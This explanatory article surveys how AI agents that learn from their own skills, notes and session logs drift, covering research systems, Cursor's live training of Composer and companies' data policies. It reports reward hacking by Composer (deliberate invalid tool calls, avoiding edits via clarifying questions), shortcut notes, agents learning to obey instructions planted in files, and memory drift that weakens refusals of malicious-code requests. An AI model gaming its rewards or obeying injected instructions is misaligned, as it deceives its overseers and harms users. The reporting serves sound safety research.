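Xia and colleagues wrote their own benchmark for the system, with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. Part I has 346 questions over 30 days and gets harder over time. Part II has 588 questions over 14 days and gradually introduces five house rules, such as a fixed timestamp format, that the agent has to work out from feedback. Some questions are multiple-choice, and others ask for a file that must pass every automatic check to count as complete.

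| Model and condition | Part I accuracy | Part I files complete | Part II accuracy | Part II files complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills and weight training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

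In Part I, the rise from 21.4 to 40.6 per cent brought Kimi-K2.5 almost level with GPT-5.2 working alone. Skills accounted for 6.9 points of the rise, and adding weight training brought another 12.3. The split was much the same in Part II. Skills alone didn't help Kimi-K2.5 complete more files in Part I. For example, in a task that asked for a log entry with four fields, the skills included a reminder of how to write the timestamp, but the model still left out the list of changes until training had updated its weights.

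The experiment had no condition that trained the weights without using skills, so the 12.3 points may have come from training alone or from training on runs that skills had already improved. In Part II, file completion rose from about 9 per cent in the first four days to 100 per cent on days 12 and 14, which Xia and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had internalized the house rules. They may be right, but the skills stayed in the context throughout, and testing the model without them would have settled the question.

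Training also had the unintended effect of slightly lowering Kimi-K2.5's multiple-choice scores as the model shifted towards working on files.

### What the version stamps check

Suppose the agent overwrites a file without a backup and gets a low score, and the system then writes a skill about backups. If the old run entered the training buffer, training would penalize the model for a mistake that the new skill already prevents. Xia and colleagues call this a stale reward. To avoid it, the software labels each trajectory with the version of the skill library the agent used. Whenever the library changes, the software deletes trajectories from older versions from the buffer. The developers added this check four days after the first release, in March 2026.

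A stamp records which library the agent had, but not whether the library was sound. For example, if an agent runs out of time because of slow tests, the system might write a skill telling it to skip those tests for small changes. Every later run would carry a current stamp, and any run whose work looked fine would go into the buffer and help train the weights. The flush would make this slightly worse, because it would discard recent runs in which the agent still ran the tests.

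Emptying the buffer also doesn't undo training that has already happened. *Skill-V* (2026) argues that a growing library must also test its existing entries against new experience and revise any that prove wrong. MetaClaw gives its skill writer the names of existing skills only to prevent duplicates.

### A library that also shrinks

*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does remove skills. It trains agents that use websites, and each round is one full generation. The agent attempts a set of tasks with its current skill library, and the software groups the successful trajectories by similarity. GPT-4o then reads at least two trajectories from a group and writes a small program for what they have in common, leaving blanks for whatever varied, such as the search term. The program enters the library only if it works on an example GPT-4o had not used. New skills can call older ones, so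 a skill for buying the cheapest item in a category can use an earlier one for searching and filtering.

Every second round, the software tidies the library by trying to reduce

$$F(L) = \sum_{\sigma \in L} |\sigma| + \sum_{\zeta \in Z^+} \min |\text{parse}(\zeta \mid L)|$$

Here $|\sigma|$ is the length of a skill $\sigma$ in the library $L$. The second term measures the shortest way to write out each past successful trajectory $\zeta$ using the library's skills and basic actions such as clicks. Adding a skill therefore lowers $F$ only if it shortens these descriptions enough to offset its own length. The software merges skills that do the same thing, turns repeated sequences into new skills, and prunes skills that no trajectory has used for two rounds. It accepts a change only if $F$ falls and success on a separate set of tasks doesn't. After five rounds the library held about 181 skills,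 compared with about 470 without this step.

At the end of each round, He and colleagues fine-tune the model on its successful trajectories and the list of skills it called. Before that, the software updates the names of merged skills and drops any trajectory that calls a pruned skill, which removes 3.6 per cent of the data on average. The researchers do this so that training never reinforces a skill they have retired.

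On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 website tasks, success rose in each of the five rounds and was still rising at the end. Two rival systems with flat libraries levelled off around the second round, and SkillRL, the strongest rival, after the third. SCAFFOLD finished at 42.7 per cent and SkillRL at 31.6. The paper also has comparisons that separate the library from the training:

| Version of the system | WebArena success after five rounds |
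|---|---|
| Training on the model's own successes, no library | 30.4% |
| Library, no training | 34.7% |
| Both, with skill calls rewritten as clicks and keystrokes for training | 38.6% |
| Full system | 42.7% |

These results support the coupling better than MetaClaw's do, because they include a version trained without a library. He and colleagues say that version's figure is low because the agent solves fewer hard tasks without skills, so it has less to learn from.

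The pruning rule removes only unused skills, though. A skill that always picks the same payment method would survive as long as the agent kept using it and the purchases went through. Another rule withdraws skills that succeed in fewer than 60 per cent of their last 20 uses, but a biased skill can still succeed. It is also unclear which trajectories make up the 3.6 per cent, since by the paper's definition a pruned skill has gone unused for two rounds. Dropping them affects only the next round of training. Each round starts from the previous round's weights, so anything the model learned from a skill before its removal can remain.

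He and colleagues acknowledge the danger in their ethics statement. Using the payment example, they warn that distillation would reinforce a bias in the skills from one round to the next, and recommend auditing the skill library each round. They did not measure such a bias, so their five rising scores don't show whether it would grow or fade over generations. Researchers continue to build similar loops. In *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*, Feng, Bo and colleagues (2026) chain together skills from earlier attempts until the agent completes a task, train the model on the result, and start the next round with the new model.

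### Freezing one half of the loop

If the notes and the weights depend on each other, stopping updates to either one should hurt performance. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce, tested this with Qwen3-8B. The model answers the same science and programming questions many times during training, and a program checks each answer. The model then writes notes on its attempts: strategies that worked on a question, lessons from its mistakes, and more general advice for groups of related questions. A teacher copy of the model receives the notes and trains the student by context distillation. The updated student makes new attempts, which are used to update the notes. After training, the researchers test the model without the notes.

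In the frozen-memory test, they built the notes with the untrained model, froze them, and then trained the student. In the frozen-model test, the notes kept changing but the weights didn't, so the model could use the notes only by reading them in its context. Another version wrote notes at every step and discarded them right after use. For comparison, they trained the model with SDPO, an existing method that works the same way but gives the teacher only feedback or a correct answer from the current batch.

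| Condition | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.9 | 27.1 |
| Notes update, weights frozen | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| Weights update, notes frozen | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| SDPO, no notes | 74.4 | 47.9 |
| Both update, notes discarded after each step | 75.7 | 48.1 |
| Both update, notes kept | 77.2 | 51.7 |

Keeping notes from step to step has a real but fairly modest benefit. The full system beats SDPO, which uses no notes, by only 2.8 points on science and 3.8 points on programming. Liu and colleagues conclude that updating notes and weights together is the main source of the improvement. The full system beats both frozen versions by more than ten points on science, but SDPO also beats both.

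On science questions, training with the frozen notes gave a score 9.4 points lower than training without notes, and in biology the gap was 19 points. Salesforce's summary of the work, *Can Language Models Remember What They Learn?*, suggests that the notes went stale as the model changed. They may also have been poor from the start, since the untrained model wrote them and it got fewer than a third of the biology questions right. Either way, the notes appeared only in the teacher's context, but training still carried their harm into the student's weights.

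In early biology runs, Liu and colleagues found that about 39 per cent of the strategies and lessons in the notes looked like shortcuts, such as general tricks for multiple-choice tests or remarks about particular answer letters. A trick like this can raise the score without teaching any biology, so checking only the answers wouldn't catch it. After the researchers added rules against shortcuts to the instructions for writing notes, the share fell to about 3 per cent. Both figures describe the notes, not the trained model.

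The student also picked up the notes' style. As training went on, it used the words "strategy", "lesson" and "behavior" more often, although its context contained no notes. Its typical biology answer was 474 tokens long, compared with 185 under SDPO. The researchers compared matching answers by hand and found that much of the extra text resembled the notes, including passages that justified an approach by its past success. None of this is harmful, and the longer answers were more accurate, but the student picked up this phrasing even though the program that checked its answers didn't reward it.

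### When a model gets used to its own library

Training with a changing library can also make a model sensitive to how the skills are worded. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the finished models and libraries from four such systems, including SkillRL, and had GPT-4o rewrite the skills. One rewrite changed only the wording, another left out necessary steps or added irrelevant ones, and a third replaced the strategy with a wrong one. The models then repeated the same tasks with the altered skills.

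Across six combinations of system and benchmark, the worst rewrite lowered the success rate by 4.9 to 12.6 percentage points, which removed 52 to 93 per cent of the benefit from having skills. In three of the six, the worst rewrite was the one that kept the meaning. For example, ReSkill completed 76.9 per cent of household tasks in AlfWorld with its own skill library, 64.3 per cent with the reworded version, and 63.3 per cent with no skills at all.

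Feng and colleagues blame these systems' shared rule of keeping a change to the library if it helps the current model. They prove that if the final library is the best candidate for the final model, no rewrite among the candidates can improve the result. This nearly restates the assumption, so their measurements are more informative. They also tested earlier versions of each model on the same final library, and in five of the six combinations, later versions generally lost more from at least one kind of rewrite.

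This could make a bad skill harder to correct. Fixing it requires a developer to change its wording, which might lower performance even though the new version is better. The model may not follow the correction closely either. SkillRL's model succeeded in 79.5 per cent of AlfWorld tasks when its skills recommended the wrong strategy, and in 74.5 per cent with no skills, so it can't simply have been following them. Perhaps a skill acts partly as a cue for behaviour already in the model's weights, but the experiment doesn't establish this, and Feng and colleagues did not test corrections to harmful skills.

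### Did anyone measure safety?

Xia and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues measured how well their systems did the tasks, but not safety. Feng and colleagues tested misleading skills, but they too counted only completed tasks. Other researchers have run the safety tests so far, and they have tested the library and the weights separately.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and let only the skill library change. It tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. All 21 combinations saved unsafe procedures, and in 15 the agent later caused harm in a new session containing only harmless requests. But an attacker had written nine of the 21 tasks in each run, so the experiment tests deliberate contamination more than ordinary drift.

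*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested MetaClaw with only its skills switched on, and OpenClaw-RL, a related system that updates only the weights. The learning phase needed no attacker. A simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it, then thanked the agent when it did. In the test phase, the user asked only for a report or summary of a new text. An outsider had inserted a similar task into that text, which the agent should not have carried out.

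Both systems became easier to exploit. With MetaClaw's skills, the share of hidden tasks that the agent carried out rose by between 14.0 and 48.8 percentage points, depending on the model. With weight training, it rose by between 3.0 and 39.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B went from 4.7 to 53.5 per cent with skills after twelve learning conversations. One skill in its library was to carry out each instruction in a file exactly once, without the condition that the user must have asked for it. A note about skipping tests loses its condition in the same way when it drops the words "for small changes".

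Wang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding conversations in which a file contained a task the user had not asked for, and the agent earned praise for leaving it alone. This cut the rate of unauthorized actions from 35.8 to 5.8 per cent in the model they used for this test. Adding the same number of conversations about files with no hidden task made almost no difference. Praise for good work was not enough unless the agent also saw cases where doing the task was wrong.

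With both halves of MetaClaw running, the over-general skill would help the agent complete tasks that users actually requested. Those runs would look successful and carry a current stamp, so they would qualify as training data for the weights. Wang and colleagues did not test this combination, so their results don't show whether the two effects would add together or whether the habit would persist after someone deleted the skill.

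## Who already trains models on their agents' logs?

MetaClaw is a research project that updates an agent's skills and weights together. Among commercial products, the clearest case of weights that change through use is Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Cursor can release a new version several times a day, each trained on how users responded to the last. Other large developers also train on users' sessions, or say in their terms that they may, but they usually release the result as a new model months later. Many other agents only save text, and their weights don't change.

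### Cursor's first live training

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned users' reactions into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

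$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Training then changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does, $R$ is the reward and $J$ is the average reward. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The average has to cover actions by the current model, so every update makes the old logs less useful. Cursor therefore released a new version and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher.

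### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that does whole tasks instead of single edits. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a developer can simulate the computer quite well but not the person who directs the agent. Live sessions avoid this problem because a real person directs the agent.

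In each cycle, software in Cursor's editor first records how users respond to the agent. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, on a set of tests that includes CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users. The whole cycle is a full generation and takes about five hours.

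Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The test ran in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the optimisation worked than that the code improved. An agent that attempted only easy edits would do well on the first measure, and at one point Composer started to avoid risky edits.

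### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never brought a negative reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

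Tab's formula suggests how the habit could take hold. In it, discarding an example is equivalent to giving it a reward of zero. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 10 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.8. A broken call is the better choice because it is discarded, which makes it worth zero. Training therefore shifts probability from genuine attempts at such tasks to other responses. Tab's designers deliberately made silence worth zero, while a data-cleaning rule had a similar effect on Composer by accident.

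Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company found the problem. Filtering logs can remove the failures that training needs to discourage, as it did here.

In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking remained advantageous however often the model did it. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function, after which the rate stabilised.

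Both habits were drift in that nobody chose them, but they came from the reward, not from anything the agents had written down. Cursor's experience is therefore evidence about the step from logs to weights in a live product, but not about the step from notes to logs.

### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any stage between collecting data and calculating the reward may have a flaw. But they think cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats scores higher. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the training setup.

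Cursor's two cases give this argument limited support. Cursor says it discovered the clarifying questions through monitoring. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the model could not learn from their annoyance.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations, where most of Composer's training still happens. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Staff saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and they added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives more elaborate examples. In one task, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase, and it worked out the missing function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct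 an outside company's interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools that are themselves agents.

The claim about users also depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state. Users can only object to what they see, and at the time Composer received their feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it had learned to skip slow tests for small changes, all three A/B measures would probably have improved. A bug that the tests would have caught might appear weeks later, perhaps in a colleague's work, with nothing to connect it to the session that caused it. If the edit exposed customers' data, the customers harmed would not have been in the conversation to object.

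Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a complete result. Their feedback on the result should be clearer, but they will see less of how the agent produced it.

### Training on what the agent writes for itself

Cursor's simulated training also covers the summaries that Composer 2 writes as short-term notes. When a task no longer fits in the context window, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so a summary that leaves out something important becomes less likely if the omission lowers the final score.

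Cursor added a form of context distillation to the training of Composer 2.5. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then carries on successfully for a few hundred more calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor goes back to that point in the log and inserts a short hint listing the available tools. The model with the hint then acts as the teacher for that turn only. Cursor used this method on habits ranging from coding style to how the model talks to users. Cursor created the hints specifically for training, whereas Procedural Memory Distillation uses notes that the model wrote itself.

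### From Cursor's logs to Grok

Cursor also used its logs to train a much more general model, Grok 4.5, jointly with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now trades as SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering existing software and developers' interactions with agents. In a footnote to the model card, SpaceXAI describes this as supplemental training on anonymised Cursor workflow data.

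Grok 4.6 is a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, according to the August update of SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), so it builds on the earlier model's training. Grok 4.6's model card reports supplemental training on Cursor data too.

During this work, an old snapshot of Cursor's own code accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor could not say how large. Cursor removed the snapshot from the data for future models, but the shared starting point still matters because a model that starts from Grok 4.5's weights may keep what those weights had already absorbed. Grok 4.7 does not inherit the snapshot's effects in this way because it has a new, larger base model, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. The announcement doesn't include information on whether users' sessions went into the new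 model.

### What other developers do

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in early 2026 that most leading models still don't learn between releases. The article describes this as sensible for now, because hostile users could otherwise make a model racist through their feedback. Jain and colleagues called Cursor's method unusual in 2025, when most other providers used fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months.

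The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks labs waste their most valuable data by learning so little from deployment. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, which currently does little to improve the models. A lab could learn from this use what organisations want from a model and which mistakes it makes when working for them. Patel argues that simulated practice can't replace this experience, because nobody can replay building a business or winning an election a thousand times in a data centre. He also sets out the opposing view that a long enough context could hold six months of experience on the job, making changes to the weights unnecessary.

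Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, GitHub's policy notice on its coding assistant Copilot, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) all allow some sessions to be used for training. Patel's complaint is therefore right about the lack of continuous learning, but overstated if it means that labs discard all the sessions.

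| Company | Sessions it may train on | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Code, prompts and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode prevents training and is on by default for Enterprise teams |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, from 24 April 2026 | Users can opt out; Business and Enterprise accounts are excluded |
| Anthropic | Chats and Claude Code sessions on Free, Pro and Max plans | Users can refuse; commercial products have separate terms |
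| OpenAI | Individuals' use of products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex | Users can opt out |

The session data GitHub lists includes the suggestions a user accepted or changed, the surrounding code, file names, the project's structure and any ratings. GitHub had already trained on sessions from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, though it gives no figures. Under these rules, GitHub trains on data from individual subscribers and Microsoft's staff, but not from other companies' business accounts.

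Anthropic describes its consumer policy as a choice to allow training, but the default changed on 25 September 2025. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that users previously had to switch training on and now have to switch it off. Anthropic keeps sessions for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. So even after a bad note is gone from a user's machine, the sessions in which Claude Code followed it can remain available for training. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training.

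### Where disclosure stops

Terms of use establish what a company may do with a session, but outsiders who want to know what it did have to consult the public summaries of training content that EU rules require. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must disclose whether they trained on users' interactions, which services these came from and whether they were text, images or something else. The summary form's section on user data has no field for how much data was used, how it was selected or what type of training it was used for.

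In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated the day before the model reached the EU market, OpenAI says it trained the model on user interactions with its other products, but not on interactions with the model itself. The exclusion reveals little, because an unreleased model has few users to learn from. The other products include ChatGPT and Codex, which had been running on older models. OpenAI also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. Output from earlier models therefore helped train a later one, but the summary doesn't show whether that output included logs of agents at work.

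xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (July 2026) answers "yes" to both questions. It adds that xAI continuously refines the model on new data, but doesn't explain how. The section on user data mentions interactions with Grok but not the trillions of tokens from Cursor. Perhaps xAI counted these tokens as third-party data, since SpaceX had not yet bought Cursor, but the section on third-party data names no datasets.

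Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 doesn't list the services that supplied user data, according to *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. By August 2026, the lab had assessed 39 such summaries and counted 20 more as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Neither OpenAI's summary nor xAI's identifies agents' notes or skill files as a separate kind of data. A note in an agent's context could still enter training as part of a session log, and the public record wouldn't show it.

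### Reusing work without changing the weights

Google and Microsoft use agents' work history in ways that don't change the model. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes three such systems. Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, a commercial platform, analyses past runs for successful patterns, detours and missing steps. It turns these into written procedures that specify when to use an approach and what to check afterwards. Microsoft reported an improvement of about 5 per cent on two benchmarks.

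The other two are research systems. Microsoft's PlugMem extracts facts and reusable skills from old interactions so that an agent doesn't have to search the full logs. Google's Dream-RSI logs which options an agent explored on a hard problem and how each turned out, then tests new search strategies against that log before running the agent again. It used up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent than one existing system. However, the log only contains outcomes for options that earlier runs tried.

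The start-up Engram has a prototype that combines stored text with weight training. Its *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes giving open models a fixed set of notes about a workplace and training them with reinforcement learning to use the notes well. One workplace was an invented law firm with about 100 million tokens of files, and another was Engram's own. The trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same models given the same notes without training.

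The trained models still did better than untrained ones after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. This is encouraging, since Feng, Wang and colleagues' models lost much of the benefit of their skills when the wording changed. According to Engram, its models learned general strategies, such as when to check a note against the original file, and did not just adapt to one text. But a separate agent running on Claude models wrote the notes, and the agents in training only read them, so their own mistakes could not enter the notes and be read back later as advice.

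## How do agents' notes go wrong as experience accumulates?

Most agents that keep notes write their own, so a mistake from one session can return as advice in the next. The notes may become less useful, so the agent solves fewer tasks, or they may make it more likely to act harmfully. Researchers measure accuracy and safety separately because an agent can get better at its job while becoming less safe. In nearly all of their experiments, the model's weights stay fixed, so any change in behaviour comes from text in the agent's context.

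### Forgetting how to solve a solved problem

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy on problems a model could already solve. The problems were puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without notes. The model then went through the same puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and updated its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6 per cent of them with the notes in its context. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

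Testing only puzzles that a model has already solved will exaggerate any decline, since some of those successes were probably lucky. The researchers therefore ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time. Its average success rate was 58.5 per cent without notes, 55.1 per cent after one pass of consolidation and 38.5 per cent after ten passes. The rate varied by about 5 points between runs, so the drop after one pass could be chance, but the drop after ten is too large for that.

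Notes often help at first, but the benefit can disappear as they accumulate. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, scores rose for about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes below the level without notes. In WebShop, a simulated shop, the Agent Workflow Memory method scored 0.64 with notes from 8 examples and 0.20 with notes from 128, the same as without notes. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for another system, ReasoningBank.

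Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their notes, letting them revise and delete entries, and tested them on the puzzles along the way.

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

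The paper describes all four models as ending at or below their level without notes, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above it. The best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate a model's accuracy. Even so, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished 10 points below their level without notes. Context length doesn't explain the decline, because padding the context to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

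### The same logs produce different notes

Identical logs gave better or worse notes depending on how the model received them, so the logs themselves were not the cause either. In AlfWorld, consolidating the logs for each kind of household chore separately gave the best notes, and consolidating all the logs together gave worse ones. Feeding the logs in batch by batch, as a working agent would have to, lowered performance by another 17 to 38 percentage points. Batches that mixed different chores did more damage than batches of one kind.

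To find out which part of the updating caused the harm, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update on the puzzles:

| What the model did at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but edited none | 64.0% |
| Added notes without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
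| Kept the raw logs and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

A ban on rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes gained another 20. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but reading old notes while writing new ones seems to do more harm, since an early mistake can then shape everything that follows. Deleting notes helped, which suggests a possible weakness in systems like MetaClaw that only add skills.

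Zhang offers an explanation in an essay also called *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*. Each consolidated note is newly generated text, not a copy. The model reads the last version, writes something that sounds like a good lesson, and treats the result as fact the next time. Words for specific details are the hardest to predict, so they are the most likely to disappear. For a puzzle about recolouring the largest object, GPT-5-mini's first note mentioned "max size". Fifty rounds later, the note referred only to the maximum of some unnamed numeric attribute, which is too vague to help a solver much.

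### How a lesson loses its conditions

Notes also go wrong when a model combines experiences that don't belong together. The puzzles came in six types, and when the model had to consolidate after every eight examples, it often merged different types into one note. One note, for puzzles about objects inside a frame, included a shape-matching step from a second type and a colouring rule from a third. With more freedom, the model eventually sorted the types correctly, but it needed 568 examples to cover all six in its store.

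Notes can also lose the conditions under which a lesson holds. In ScienceWorld, a model noted that tasks involving a change of state may require a lighter, a fire or an oven, which is good advice for melting something but not for freezing it. In the same study, notes accumulated over 15 tasks scored 203 points lower in total than notes written fresh for each task, and a judge model found overgeneralised entries about five times as often in the accumulated notes.

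Notes can also become too narrow. After a model practiced repeatedly on one type of puzzle, its notes still worked for the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations.

A single bad entry can hurt performance. On WebShop, removing one stored workflow raised the success rate, because that workflow had led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now".

Recent models make similar mistakes in other settings. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that tried to fuse jade with opal in a crafting game and got worthless slag. It then wrote itself instructions to avoid all fusions at the higher levels, including combinations it had never tried, and its score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), Grok 4.7 ran a simulated store and concluded from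 eight days of records that failing to fill orders did not put customers off. This was true in one version of the simulation. In the other, the affected customers' orders fell to 11 to 20 per cent of normal, and on day 89 the notes still listed the question as unverified. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

### Keeping the raw logs

An agent can avoid many of these problems by keeping its old logs and reading them directly. Zhang and colleagues compared this with several ways of writing notes. On AlfWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54 per cent of tasks without memory, 90 per cent with the logs, and between 58 and 85 per cent with consolidated notes. The results were less clear on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68 per cent without memory, 66 per cent with all the logs and 74 per cent with the best notes.

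On the puzzles, the researchers also let the model choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate a log. It mostly kept logs and reached about twice the accuracy of a model that had to consolidate every time. A version that could not consolidate did just as well. But Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent with years of experience will have to summarise it somehow.

### Bug fixing and malware

An agent's notes could also make it less safe without making it less skilled. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 ordinary software bugs over three rounds and write down the strategies that had worked. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the notes, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and produced the harmful result for 0.6 per cent (the attack success rate). With the notes in its context,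 it refused 54.4 per cent and produced the harmful result for 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter counted as neither.

The notes may not have caused the whole drop in refusals. The prompt that contained them also encouraged the agent to use its strategies and memories to complete the current task, which the prompt without notes did not. When the researchers described the notes as for reference only, the refusal rate rose to 66.9 per cent, still more than 30 points below the original level. This suggests that the framing accounts for some of the drop.

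### Shortcuts from past success

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents copy shortcuts that used to earn good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had worked well before, but the new patient had been shot. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

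Across seven models, agents given misleading records acted inappropriately in an average of 71.8 per cent of cases, but made no such mistakes without the records. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the result shows how models respond to misleading records, not how often agents would produce them.

They therefore let a record build up on its own at a simulated customer service desk. Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of requests and stored its ratings, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and it favoured refunds after that.

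This is a vivid example of drift, but it seems to come from a single run with only ten test requests. It is also unclear how realistic the ratings were, because the rating instructions in the paper's appendix are for a drone seller and reward the seller only for lying about the product, which doesn't fit a refund desk.

### Self-training without notes

Shao and colleagues separately tested systems that change their weights and use no notes. In one of these, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them, and trains on the results through reinforcement learning. After this training, the share of safe responses from four Qwen2.5 models fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The two models specialised in code had refused about a third of requests for malicious code before training. Afterwards, the smaller one refused 0.6 per cent and the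 larger one 5.0 per cent.

The safety scores of two models declined gradually over 200 training steps, with no single event like the refund to explain it. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe even when the problems they had invented contained nothing explicitly harmful.

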